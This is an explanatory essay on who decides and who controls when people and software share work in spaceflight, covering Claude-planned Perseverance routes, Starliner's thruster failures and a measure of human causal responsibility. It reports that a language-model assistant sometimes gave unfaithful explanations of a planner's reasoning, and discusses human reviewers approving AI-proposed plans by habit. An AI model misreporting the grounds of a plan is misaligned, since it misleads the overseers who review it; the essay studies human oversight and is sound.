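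Ho and colleagues built a planner with this kind of trade-off for a simulated lunar rover modelled on NASA's VIPER, which is meant to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. The program selects ten candidate drilling sites using a weighted sum of each site's expected scientific value and the uncertainty about that value. It then picks three that the rover can visit quickly. A heavier weight on expected value sends the rover where scientists already expect to find something, while a heavier weight on uncertainty sends it where they know less. Geologists could reasonably disagree about the weights, but someone has to set them before the program can run. An engineer can find these weights in the code, but Claude's equivalent may not be written down anywhere.

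Perseverance already makes some choices of this sort on Mars. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes onboard software that makes scheduling decisions on the spot to waste less time and energy. According to JPL, the rover can use the power it saves for more science or longer drives. Someone has to rank these goals. If the scientists haven't done so for the situation that arises, the software will apply a general rule that people wrote earlier.

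### Does a veto make someone the decider?

One could say that the decision belongs to whoever can veto it. JPL's engineers could have refused to send Claude's route, and the rover would have stayed where it was. This view matches formal authority, and it stops people from blaming a program for a plan they were free to reject.

But a veto settles only whether a proposed plan goes ahead, not which plan someone proposes. When Perseverance drives in the mode that stops at obstacles, its software can halt the drive at any point but can't pick another way round, so it doesn't choose the route. People can also take the veto away. In late 2024 the ground was so featureless that the rover's cameras couldn't track its movement, and the software cut short two drives. For the next drive, the planners disabled the usual protection and required a successful reading only once every 20 metres. The software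 could no longer stop the drive at the first few failures, but the planners chose the route both before and after this change.

A person with a veto can be in a similar position. Imagine a reviewer who would value three possible routes at 10, 7 and 3, and a day without driving at 0. If the machine submits only the route worth 3, she will approve it, because it is better than staying put. Her approval is sincere, but she never had the chance to choose the best route. To get a better one, she would have to suspect that it exists and have the time and information to look for it.

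Even an expert reviewer can lack the information needed to check a plan. Ho and colleagues point out that their planner's output doesn't trace back to the scientific objectives that the science team has to verify, so they built a language-model assistant to explain the plans. In their best version, 90.9% of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's results, compared with 26.7% when the same model had no tools or documents. A second AI model graded the answers, and it agreed with the researchers on 87.8% of a sample they labeled by hand.

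About one answer in eleven was therefore still unfaithful. The assistant reliably looked up facts such as the length of a plan, but it was least consistent when explaining why the planner did something, which is what a reviewer most needs to ask about. These explanations varied with the wording of the question. When asked how the planner weighed ice against uncertainty, the assistant sometimes wrongly said that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. A scientist who believed this would approve the plan while misunderstanding its goal. The researchers used a prepared set of questions, so they measured the quality of the explanations but not how well real scientists use them to review plans.

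The assistant may help more by letting the reviewer ask for alternatives. In one test the researchers made the planner visit the sites in a different order, and the plan took 24.45 hours instead of 20.15, exceeding the 24-hour limit. A scientist who has seen her preferred order fail this way has a reason to accept the original plan, and she has chosen it over an alternative instead of approving the only plan on her screen.

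Time may become the harder problem. Anthropic says JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, and it expects operators to fit in more drives as a result. A planner has to study the ground to place every waypoint, but a reviewer can accept a finished route after a glance. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by 53.2%, and that because of budget cuts the team could replace only 40% of them. Nothing suggests that anyone rushed the December review. But a small team with more routes to check could easily start to approve them by habit, and its approval would then be little different from a failure to object.

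In December the engineers were in a much stronger position than the reviewer with one route on her screen. They had years of experience and pictures that the model lacked, and they used both to change the route. It seems fair to say that they chose the opening stretch on 10 December and the line through the corridor, and approved the rest knowing enough to refuse it. Claude chose most of the waypoints, since an engineer who leaves a good waypoint in place agrees with the choice but doesn't make it. The rover's safe arrival doesn't show how closely the engineers checked those waypoints, because its own software might have steered around a hazard that both they and Claude had missed.

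## Action and control: who was flying the spacecraft

On its December drives, Perseverance followed commands that engineers had sent from Earth, turned its own wheels and corrected its path with its own software. These are all ways of acting, but different parties can do each one. A party issues a command when it tells a machine what to do. It executes a command when it moves the hardware, for example by opening a thruster's valves. It controls the outcome if it can notice that something is going wrong and correct it in time.

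Because of the signal delay, the rover's engineers could issue commands but could not control the drive. An astronaut flying with a stick, by contrast, can correct the ship's motion from one second to the next, though she doesn't open the valves herself. Control can also be partial. On the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in June 2024, Butch Wilmore found that he could stop the ship from rolling but could not move it forward.

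### From the hand controller to the thrusters

A spacecraft can move in six ways, called degrees of freedom. It can shift forward or back, left or right, and up or down, and it can pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll. Pilots often have one hand controller for shifting the ship and another for turning it. Victor Glover used two such controllers to fly Orion on Artemis II, according to Starlust's *Artemis II completes proximity operations demonstration; Orion's perigee raise burn to follow*.

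In a typical modern design, a turn by hand goes through these steps (the numbers are only for illustration):

1. The pilot tilts the stick, and a sensor converts the tilt into a number.
2. The software treats this number as a target, such as a nose-up turn of 0.5 degrees per second.
3. It compares the target with the measured rate. If the ship is turning at 0.2 degrees per second, it is 0.3 short.
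4. It selects thrusters whose combined push will close the gap without disturbing the ship's other motions, and calculates how long each should fire.
5. The valves open, the thrusters fire, and the software measures the rate again.

Releasing the stick is also a command, because it sets the target turn rate to zero and the software then fires thrusters to stop the turn.

Wilmore compared Starliner to the F-18 fighter, where the stick signals a computer, which calculates how far to move each control surface. In an interview for Berger's *Starliner’s flight to the space station was far wilder*, he said he had never before had a reason to think about how Starliner's software kept the ship balanced.

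The balancing happens in step 4, and a simplified Starliner shows why it matters. The ship has 28 small thrusters in four housings, called doghouses, spaced evenly around its rear section. Two thrusters in each doghouse face backwards and push the ship forward. Treat each of these pairs as one unit, and let t, b, p and s be the fraction of full thrust, from 0 to 1, that the top, bottom, port (left) and starboard (right) pairs deliver. If each pair can push with force F at a distance r from the ship's centre line, then:

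forward push = F(t + b + p + s)

pitching torque = rF(b − t)

yawing torque = rF(p − s)

To go straight ahead, the ship needs both torques (turning forces) to be zero, so t must equal b and p must equal s. If the top and bottom pairs fail, the port and starboard pairs can still push it straight ahead at half strength. If the bottom and port pairs fail, b and p are zero, so t and s must be zero too, and the ship can't push itself straight ahead even though half its rear thrusters work. The real ship has other thrusters that could cancel some of the turning, but Wilmore made the same distinction. He could manage without all four thrusters at the top and bottom, but not without those at the bottom and on the port side.

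The pilot moves the hand controller the same way in all these cases, but the ship's response depends on which thrusters the software can still use and how it combines them. In the mode called "manual", a person supplies the targets and the software works out how to meet them.

### Apollo 11 and Artemis II

Neil Armstrong and the guidance computer shared control of the lunar module during the Moon landing on 20 July 1969. Armstrong saw that the automatic descent was taking the craft towards a field of boulders, and he took over to fly past it. He switched the computer to a mode that let him command the craft's tilt and rate of descent. He set the tilt with a hand controller. Tilting the craft changed its speed across the ground because the main engine pushed in whatever direction the craft was pointing. Each click of a small switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second.

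The computer adjusted the engine's throttle to hold the rate of descent Armstrong had selected, and fired the small thrusters to hold the craft's tilt. Armstrong controlled where the craft came down, since he could see the ground and correct the path. They both controlled how fast it came down, as he could correct the rate with another click and the computer corrected smaller departures between clicks. Armstrong landed by hand in the sense that he steered to a safe spot, but he did not work the throttle himself.

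About three hours after Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026, Orion had finished its automated backflip and stopped about 300 feet from the detached upper stage. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* describes how Houston gave permission to begin the test, and Reid Wiseman and Glover took manual control. For about 70 minutes, the crew used Orion's navigation sensors and thrusters to manoeuvre near the stage while controllers in Houston monitored the ship (NASA, 2026). After the test, Orion moved away with an automatic burn.

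On the fourth day, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen flew Orion by hand for 41 minutes and tried two thruster modes, according to NASA. One gave them six degrees of freedom, so they could turn and shift the ship at the same time. The other gave them three, which can save fuel, as Starlust's *Artemis II astronauts Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen complete manual piloting demo* (2026) explains. An investigator who found only "manual" in the log would still need to know the thruster mode to tell what the pilots could command. The 41 minutes don't measure the crew's share of the work, because the software may have selected every thruster firing.

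### Starliner loses its thrusters

On 6 June 2024, Starliner carried Wilmore and Suni Williams towards the International Space Station. Boeing had contracted NASA's mission control in Houston to operate the flight. NASA later chartered an independent team to investigate what went wrong, and released the team's report in February 2026. The report found that five thrusters shut off during the approach and four came back. The order of events below comes from Wilmore's account, given almost ten months after the flight, and the number of thrusters out of action at each point follows from that account.

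| Event | Thrusters out | Who or what was steering | Further failures the ship could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 1 | Software | Not stated |
| Second failure, close to the station | 2 | Software, then Wilmore | One |
| Third failure | 3 | Wilmore | None |
| Fourth failure | 4 | Wilmore | Full control already lost |
| First restart by the ground | 2 | Wilmore's hands off the controls | One |
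| Fifth failure | 3 | Wilmore | None |
| Second restart by the ground | 1 | Wilmore's hands off the controls | Not stated |
| Final approach and docking | 1 | Software | Not stated |

After the fourth failure, Starliner could no longer move forward towards the station, and its control of pitch and yaw had degraded, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Engineers call this a loss of control in six degrees of freedom, though the ship was not tumbling. The investigators concluded that it could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again.

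The simplified model fits this. Wilmore said the first three failures included two bottom thrusters and one on the port side. With both bottom thrusters out, the ship needed at least one port and one starboard thruster to go straight ahead. Losing the other port thruster would have made that impossible, though Wilmore didn't say which thruster failed fourth.

#### What the software did by itself

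Not all of the thrusters had failed completely. When pressure in a thruster dropped, fault-detection software stopped the ship from using that thruster. *Starliner*'s designers set it up this way to keep unburned propellant from building up and exploding, according to New Space Economy's summary of the investigation.

A physical fault weakened Starliner's thrusters, and the software then deselected them, so the pilot could no longer use them. The investigation's most probable causes, reprinted by SpaceQ (2026), include oxidizer turning partly to vapour and Teflon parts in the valves swelling out of shape, both of which reduce thrust. SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing’s Starliner CFT Docks with ISS Despite Thruster Issues* reported that on the day of the docking, Boeing's Mark Nappi insisted the thrusters had "worked great" and said that conditions Boeing had put in the software were causing it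 to deselect them. The investigation's findings undercut his first claim, but he was right about the software.

The investigators found that Wilmore's manual piloting "did not specifically contribute" to the thruster shutdowns, but they listed the mechanical demand from the guidance system's firing requests as a probable factor. Both findings can be true because the software requests the firings in both manual and automated flight. Two thrusters had also failed before he took over. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) describes a test that fired a new thruster in more than 1,000 pulses to simulate the flight up to docking, including the manual flying. Because the test combined both kinds of flying, it could not by itself separate their effects.

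#### What the pilot did

Wilmore took manual control about 260 metres from the station. After the third failure he could still steer, but Starliner responded sluggishly and felt different from the day before. After the fourth, he had to stay near the station but could not move towards it. Starliner would tend to drift away because it was slightly below the station, and a ship in a lower orbit moves faster.

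He also had to keep the nose pointed at the station, because the navigation system used the station as its visual reference. Williams recalled that the ship had started to deviate and that both of them were getting nervous, since even in manual mode the software would have aborted the approach automatically if the ship had deviated too far.

#### What the ground did

The flight rules required Starliner to leave after losing so many thrusters. Wilmore didn't know at the time that flight directors were already discussing a waiver. They waived the rule before docking. The investigators later praised the decision to continue. They judged that backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thruster problems worse.

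The controllers also decided to restart the thrusters, which required Wilmore to let go of the controls. He waited until the ship seemed stable enough and called "Hands off." The controllers then sent commands that overrode the flight computer and fired the thrusters it had shut off. Two of them started working again, but then a fifth thruster failed. After a second round of restarts, only one thruster was still out of service.

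Thruster B1A3 gave 11 percent of its thrust in one firing and none in the next, so the team deselected it, according to Inverse's *A Weird Final Test for Boeing’s Starliner Uncovered the Likely Cause*. The software had also deselected it earlier, but the team reversed the software's choice for the other four thrusters.

With the thrusters back, the ground asked Wilmore to return Starliner to automatic flight. He was reluctant because he feared he might not get manual control back if he needed it again. During training, he had warned flight directors that he might refuse such a request. But with only one thruster down, he agreed. The ship stopped 10 metres from the station while the mission team checked that it was ready, and the software then completed the docking.

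### Who did what, and what nobody can yet say

The right-hand column lists questions that the astronauts' interviews, NASA's statements and the investigators' main findings leave open.

| Party | What it did | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flight software | Selected thrusters in both modes, shut off five of them and flew the docking | How did it redistribute firings as thrusters dropped out? |
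| Wilmore | Held the ship near the station, chose when to let go and agreed to return to automatic flight | How far would the ship have drifted without him? |
| Williams | Followed the ship's deviation and, like Wilmore, thought they should dock | Which actions did she take at the controls, if any? |
| Ground team | Waived the flight rule, overrode the computer and restarted four thrusters | Who gave each order, and exactly when? |
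| Designers | Set the limits for shutting off a thruster and aborting the approach | How did they choose these limits? |

The two accounts of the restart also differ. NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*, published the same day, describes the crew manually piloting the ship at a stop 200 metres from the station while mission teams fired the thrusters. Wilmore said his hands were off the controls. Both can be true if the ship stayed in manual mode and he made no inputs during the firings. In that case, the software may have been holding the ship's orientation with the remaining thrusters, or the ship may have been drifting briefly. Neither account settles this, so it remains unclear who was in control at a delicate moment of the flight.

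The full investigation report may not settle the question either, at least for the public. NASA blacked out many details in the sections on the technical causes, along with most of the pictures of spacecraft systems. On an aviation forum, ORAC (2026) complains that the redactions include the diagrams a reader would need to understand the loss of control.

Some of the evidence may never have been recorded. According to New Space Economy's summary, thruster commands could be as short as five milliseconds, and the ship recorded pressure readings too slowly to catch many of them. SpaceQ lists faster sampling among the investigation's lessons. Even with an unredacted report, an engineer might therefore be unable to match each movement of Wilmore's hand to the firings that followed.

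The evidence still shows that the ground's restart made a difference, because a ship that can't move forward can't dock. It is harder to establish how much difference Wilmore made, because that depends on whether the software could have held Starliner near the station with the same four thrusters out. If it could not, the automatic abort might have sent the crew away from the station in a ship that Wilmore doubted could get them home. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, there was concern at the time that without some recovery neither docking nor a return to Earth would be controllable.

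A simulation could test this by repeating the approach without a pilot. Until someone publishes one, the evidence for Wilmore's contribution is mainly his own account and the investigators' judgement. In a passage that ORAC's post quotes, the investigators credited "the precise actions of the crew and flight control team" with preventing a possible loss of the crew, without separating the two groups' contributions.

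### When either safeguard would have been enough

If Starliner had instead drifted towards the station, Wilmore would have backed it away in time. If he hadn't, an automatic abort would have done so. Starliner would have hit the station only if neither Wilmore nor the abort had backed it away.

| | Automatic abort working | No automatic abort |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot acts | No collision | No collision |
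| Pilot does not act | No collision | Collision |

A natural way to measure a party's contribution is to compare what happened with what would have happened without that party. If a safe outcome scores 1 and a collision scores 0, the pilot's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, because the score would still be 1 without him. The software's contribution is also 0, for the same reason. But without either of them the score would be 0, so together they contributed 1.

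When both parties are necessary, the measure instead gives too high a total. Suppose that Starliner could dock only because Wilmore held it in place and the ground restarted the thrusters. If either had been absent, the docking would have failed, so each contributes 1, and the total is 2 for a single docking. The measure correctly shows whether the docking could have succeeded without one party, but its values are not shares. Shapley shares, a method from game theory, would give each party half in both cases.

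Looking at who acted first helps with part of the problem. If Wilmore would back away at 30 metres and the abort would start at 20, he stops the ship and the abort never runs. The log would show this, even though the comparison still gives him no credit. Measuring the distance at which the ship stopped would credit him with 10 metres of extra safety. The software would still get no credit, although the crew had good reason to want it there.

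Suppose a pilot fails to act in 1 out of 100 approaches that would otherwise end in a collision, and the abort fails in 1 out of 50. If the failures are independent, both happen in 1 out of 5,000 such approaches. Removing the pilot raises the risk of collision to 1 in 50, and removing the abort raises it to 1 in 100. Each safeguard therefore clearly lowers the risk before a flight, even if it doesn't change the outcome of a particular flight because the other one works.

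The figure of 1 in 5,000 holds only if the failures are independent. The second safeguard would add much less protection than that figure implies if the pilot and the abort software relied on the same camera, as the Artemis II crew and Houston may have relied on the same cabin sensor.

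## Does greater capability make attribution harder? The argument and its objections

In the imagined Starliner collision, the pilot would get all the credit for a safe outcome if the ship had no automatic abort. The abort makes the ship safer, but it also makes it harder to say who kept it safe. The same may happen wherever software becomes more capable, and the reasoning can be set out in four premises:

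1. As long as each party does things that the other can't, their roles reveal who did what.
2. Greater capability creates overlap. The crew and the software can then both detect a fault, diagnose it and choose a response.
3. Where they overlap, the work shifts between them from moment to moment, and each acts on what the other has produced.
4. The operator often can't inspect the machine's grounds in the time available.

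It follows that roles stop showing where a result came from.

Suppose a pump is rattling and the log contains a diagnosis of a worn bearing. If the software can only display the vibration, a person made the diagnosis. If the software can also diagnose pumps, the diagnosis might have come from the software or the astronaut, or she might have thought of the bearing only after seeing the software's warning. She could work out which if she knew what the warning was based on and whether she would have reached the same conclusion without it. With an engine burn due in minutes, she probably has no time to find out.

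The conclusion concerns only roles. An investigator might still trace the diagnosis through recordings, interviews or a simulation.

### From Fitts's list to shared work

Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people and machines in eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list. The list appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that Paul Fitts edited. They judged people better at six things: noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning from examples to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at the other five: responding quickly and precisely, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

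The division of work on a spacecraft was never clean enough for an investigator to attribute most of it by kind, with precisely timed thruster firings credited to the machine and improvised repairs to the crew. A history of engineering psychology from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) notes that people usually perform their assigned functions best when machines help them to sense, process and display information. Even so, the roles of crew and machine used to rule out many possible attributions. Armstrong and the guidance computer shared control of the Moon landing, but the computer could not have noticed the boulders.

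Machines have since gained several of the abilities on the human side of the list. Software can search large collections of documents, and machine learning is a way of reasoning from examples. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, reviewed the research since 1983 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They write that machines now sometimes rival or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human. Their review, which is not peer-reviewed, also found near-unanimous advice that people should keep the final decision in high-risk work, because machines lack the necessary judgement. But software may still be capable of making a decision that a rule reserves for people, and Perseverance has already driven between waypoints that an AI model chose.

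Overlap causes trouble mainly when tasks move between parties, which engineers have increasingly allowed. Xu, Miao and colleagues (2024) report in *Intuitive interaction flow* that critics found the Fitts list too rigid for changing conditions, and that dynamic function allocation, which reassigns tasks during the work, gradually replaced it. Dickerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person and a robot assembled a device. An algorithm divided up the tasks, then monitored the person's speed and errors. If the person slowed down or made too many mistakes, the robot received more of the tasks until the person improved. An inspector could not determine from the original assignment who had fitted a particular part, but could from a log of the changes.

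A log helps less when one party reworks what another has produced. Stanford University (2025) reported the first use of AI to help control a robot on the International Space Station, a free-flying machine called Astrobee. Operators specified where it should start and finish and which virtual obstacles it should avoid. An AI model suggested an initial path, which a conventional optimisation program used to work out the final one. According to TUN's *AI Helps Free-Flying NASA Robot Navigate the Space Station*, the team ran 18 paths twice, with and without the AI's suggestion, and found the AI-assisted method 50 to 60% faster. That comparison measures the gain in speed, but not how much the AI, the optimiser and the operators each contributed to a finished path.

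Critics of function allocation also reject what they call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one part of a person's job and leave the rest unchanged. If that were true, an investigator could settle attribution simply by moving the task from the person's list to the machine's. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, give the example of a household robot. The robot does the chore, but its owner takes on the new tasks of setting its goals, monitoring its progress and stepping in when something goes wrong.

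Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, use the term interdependence for the relationships through which people and machines manage their reliance on one another. They compare it to playing a piece as a duet instead of a solo, where the notes are the same but each player also has to follow the other. Some interdependence is unavoidable, as when two parties need the same resource, and some is optional, such as a warning or a helpful remark. An optional remark can change what an astronaut does even if no person or machine was assigned to make it.

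### What a machine can do and what people let it do

However, a capable machine creates overlap only if people let it use its abilities. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two meanings of machine autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the machine's ability to take care of itself, which is close to capability. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control, which depends on the authority people give it.

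NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A failure would have been so costly that a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they use over-trust for the opposite mistake of giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

The decisions of a rover under such close direction are easy to attribute. The rover may be able to find its own way around a rock, but if the engineers specify every move, they have chosen the route. Better navigation software would not change that until they let it steer or started to take its advice. An agency can therefore make attribution harder by relaxing a rule, without improving the software.

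### A machine that does everything

If software did all the work, there would be no doubt about who had done it. Attribution should therefore be hardest when people and machines can both do the job, and become easier again as the machines take over.

A simple model helps to test this. Suppose the crew can solve a fraction h of all faults without help, the software can solve a fraction m, and success on a given fault is independent for the two. Then both could solve hm of the faults, and at least one could solve h + m − hm. Among the faults that at least one of them could solve, the fraction that either could have solved alone is:

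overlap = hm / (h + m − hm)

| Faults the crew can solve | Faults the software can solve | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 47% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 10% | 99% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, and in practice a fault that is hard for one party is probably hard for the other too, which would make the overlap larger. But the model does produce a peak. While the crew's skill stays at 90%, better software only increases the overlap, up to 90% for software that never fails. The overlap shrinks in the last two rows because the crew can no longer solve the faults.

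People may well lose that ability. Xu and colleagues recount the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paradox that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. In a model based on information theory, the human contribution also falls as the machine improves. So attribution can become easy again, as the objection says, but on a spacecraft this would often mean that the crew could no longer help.

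Missions are still some way from that point. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, judges that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of spaceflight and keep travellers safe. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a US Defense Science Board task force, which held in a 2012 report that people supervise every machine to some degree. Even if a ship flew itself, people would have designed it and chosen its destination.

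Engineers also have reasons to limit automation to a moderate level, in which the software acts after a person approves, or acts and gives the person a limited time to intervene. The papers that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed overwhelmingly recommend this level, partly to keep operators skilled and alert. A space agency that follows this advice keeps its crews able to do the software's work, so the overlap between their abilities and the software's stays large.

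### Better logs

Software can record every command it issues to the millisecond, while people forget or misremember what they did. Handing work to software might therefore give investigators better evidence than they have had before.

A detailed log gives investigators better evidence about the software than about the crew. Johnson and Vera observe that technology now collects huge amounts of data about its own state and surroundings but often leaves out the people it works with. An investigator with such a log could list every thruster firing and still not know which display the pilot was looking at. She might then give the software too much credit because it left more traces.

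Aviation has a similar gap in its records. Johnson and Vera note that people often blame human error for more than 80% of airline accidents. But in a 2013 study they cite, pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. The figure is self-reported, but it suggests how much accident statistics leave out, since a problem that a pilot resolves causes no accident and usually leads to no investigation.

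Regulators can fill part of the gap by requiring a record of what people do. California made companies that tested self-driving cars report each time a safety driver took over, and which takeovers had prevented an accident. Johnson and Vera give figures from around 2017, when the best company had one takeover about every 5,000 miles and one that prevented an accident about every 50,000 miles. If both figures describe the same cars, roughly nine in ten takeovers did not prevent an accident. The log can be used to count takeovers, but to identify the ones that prevented an accident, somebody has to work out what the car would have done without the driver.

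### Bad design

Perhaps attribution is hard because designers have built machines that are hard to follow, not because the machines are more capable. Johnson and Vera's account of a robot vacuum cleaner supports this, since the newer model is both more capable and easier to understand. The first Roomba moved at random until it bumped into something. The later Roomba 980 builds a map of the room and plans its route, and its app shows the owner what it has cleaned and how long a job will take.

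The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Operators often can't inspect a machine's grounds, but this doesn't follow from the machine's capability, and designers can do something about it. An assistant that names the document behind each statement, as SpaceHMchat usually does, gives its operator something to check. She still needs time to read the document, and designers can't give her more time before an engine burn.

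But good design will not remove the overlap, and it may mix the parties' work more thoroughly. Johnson and Vera argue that the more intelligent a machine is, the more it needs the skills to work with people. Bradshaw and colleagues describe analysts and software agents working together to interpret a cyberattack in nearly real time, and say that in work this close it no longer makes sense to speak of one party handing a task to the other.

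A designer could make the contributions easier to separate by having the astronaut and the software each record a diagnosis of the rattling pump before seeing the other's. The log would show who had thought of the bearing. But the delay might matter in an emergency, and neither could build on the other's early observations. Few crews would want to work this way on every fault just to help a later investigator.

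### Teams made up only of people

Flight controllers had overlapping skills and built on one another's suggestions long before they had capable software. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill point out in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation* that astronauts on a spacewalk have limited autonomy, because they may have to wait for controllers to create or change a procedure. The astronaut carries out the plan, but it comes from many specialists, each with different data, so an outsider would have trouble saying which of them had thought of it.

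This objection is correct, and the first three premises apply to people as well as machines. But capable software extends the problem to the boundary between people and their computers, which used to be fairly clear. An investigator who couldn't separate two controllers' contributions could at least separate both from what their computers did. Caldwell and colleagues describe the boundaries between human and automatic control as fluid and sometimes conflicting. The boundary between people and computers matters more than the one between two controllers because, as Bradshaw and colleagues emphasise, we hold only people responsible for what happens.

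Software also differs from a human colleague in an investigation. A controller can explain why she made a suggestion, and although she may misremember, she can often say whether she was guessing. A language model can also produce an explanation, but it may have little to do with what led to the original answer. However, an investigator can rerun a copy of the software with one input changed, which is impossible with a controller. The Astrobee team did something similar when it flew each path with and without the AI's suggestion. Rerunning the software doesn't show how the crew would have responded to a different suggestion, so the investigator would have to predict that to replay a whole flight.

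### Three different difficulties

Sometimes attribution is hard because nobody recorded the facts. Starliner stored its pressure readings too slowly to catch many short thruster firings, and no instrument recorded what made Wilmore confident enough to let go of the controls. Greater capability can make the facts easier to record, because more of the work happens in software, which can log it. But the grounds for a learned model's output are harder to record than those for a simple rule's output, and people's work moves towards monitoring and setting goals, which may leave no trace. Better instruments and early interviews would help however capable the software is.

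In other cases, the facts are complete but support more than one answer. Investigators with a perfect recording of the imagined Starliner approach could agree on every fact, yet one could credit the pilot because he acted, another could say he made no difference, and a third could divide the credit equally. Greater capability directly worsens this difficulty, because each new task that both the person and the machine can do creates more such cases. The difficulty eases only if one of them loses the ability or permission to do the task.

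Contributions may also have no common unit. Johnson and Vera draw on a 1972 classification of group tasks by the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In an additive task, such as picking up litter, each member's contribution adds to the total, so individual shares can be measured by weighing the bags. In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. A platoon, for example, has crossed a bridge only when its last soldier is over, and there is no comparable way to measure how much each soldier contributed to the crossing.

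Much of the work in a complex plant or spacecraft is more like the platoon's. Dickerson and colleagues describe a tube bursting in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The protection system normally shuts the reactor down, operators follow procedures to isolate the damaged generator, and water circulates naturally to cool the fuel. An electronic signal, a series of human actions and a physical property of water all contribute to the safe outcome, and there is no obvious scale for adding them up.

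Attribution was already difficult when people and machines had separate talents, and greater capability may sometimes make it easier. When software could only display a pump's vibration, there was no sensible way to compare its work with an astronaut's diagnosis. Once both can diagnose pumps, trainers can give them the same hundred faults and count how many each gets right. Trainers still can't use those scores to work out how much each contributed to a diagnosis they reached together.

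## Causal contribution: a measure from information theory

When an astronaut and a diagnostic program work on a fault together, the log can show what the program reported and what happened next. If the program's reports alone are enough to predict every outcome, the astronaut seems to have added little. If the reports don't help predict the outcomes, something else must have determined them, probably the astronaut. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this reasoning into a number between 0 and 1. They call it causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to an outcome rather than her assigned duties or any blame she deserves.

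### Entropy

The model measures uncertainty with entropy, a quantity that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Suppose a capsule's approach to a space station can end in two ways: it continues to the docking port or it aborts. If Z is the outcome and p is the probability of an abort, the entropy of Z is

H(Z) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. If half of all approaches end in an abort, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If only one in ten does, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses "continue" will usually be right. If no approach ever ends in an abort, the outcome is certain and the entropy is 0.

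Conditional entropy, written H(Z|A), is the uncertainty about Z that remains on average for someone who knows A. If A is the day of the week, knowing it probably doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so H(Z|A) equals H(Z). If A is a video of the whole approach, no uncertainty remains, so H(Z|A) is 0.

### The operator's share

Douer and Meyer divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The human and the automation can both take part in each stage and can pass their results to each other. Z is the action that the joint system finally carries out, and A is everything that the automation measured, concluded and selected along the way. The human's share is

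human share = H(Z|A) / H(Z)

This is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains once A is known. A share of 0 means that A settles the outcome, so Douer and Meyer conclude that the human added nothing of her own. A share of 1 means that A does not help predict the outcome. Their model has no other source of uncertainty, so the human must have determined the outcome.

For example, suppose a capsule's docking alarm displays "abort" in half of all approaches and "continue" in the other half. A real alarm would display "abort" far less often, but equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The operator makes the final choice and sometimes overrides the alarm, changing "abort" to "continue" as often as the reverse. Half of the approaches still end in an abort, so H(Z) is 1 bit.

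If she departs from the alarm in 20% of cases, someone who sees "abort" on the display knows there is an 80% chance that she will abort. The remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. The uncertainty is the same when the display shows "continue", so her share is 0.72.

| How often the operator departs from the alarm | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
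| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

She overruled the alarm in only 5% of the approaches, but nobody can tell from the display which ones those will be, so there is some uncertainty about every approach. This is why her share can be 0.29 even though she did not decide 29% of the approaches.

The shares would also start to fall if the table continued past 50%. An operator who departs from the alarm in 99% of cases gets 0.08, and one who always does the opposite gets 0, because anyone who knows her habit can predict the outcome from the display. She has reversed every outcome, so a share of 0 doesn't always mean that the human made no difference.

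Something other than the human can also produce a share above 0. Douer and Meyer assume no noise inside the joint system, so they can attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. Suppose she always follows the alarm, but a faulty command link reverses 5% of her choices. The formula would give her a share of 0.29, all of it caused by the link. On a ship like Starliner, whose thrusters dropped out during the approach, an investigator would have to separate what the pilot commanded from what the hardware did before using the formula.

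### Why better software lowers the share

An operator can still make the final decision and lose most of her share of the causal contribution to it. Suppose she watches the approach through a camera and judges correctly 90% of the time whether the capsule should abort. The software uses a different instrument, and its errors are independent of hers. Half of the approaches call for an abort, and a needless abort is as bad as a missed one. When the software's result differs from her own judgment, she should follow whichever is more reliable.

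| Software is right | What she should follow when they disagree | How often she departs from the software | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | The camera | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | The camera | 26% | 0.83 |
| 85% | The camera | 22% | 0.76 |
| 95% | The software | 0% | 0 |

Her authority is the same in every row. In the last row she could still overrule the software, but she should not, because it is right more often than she is.

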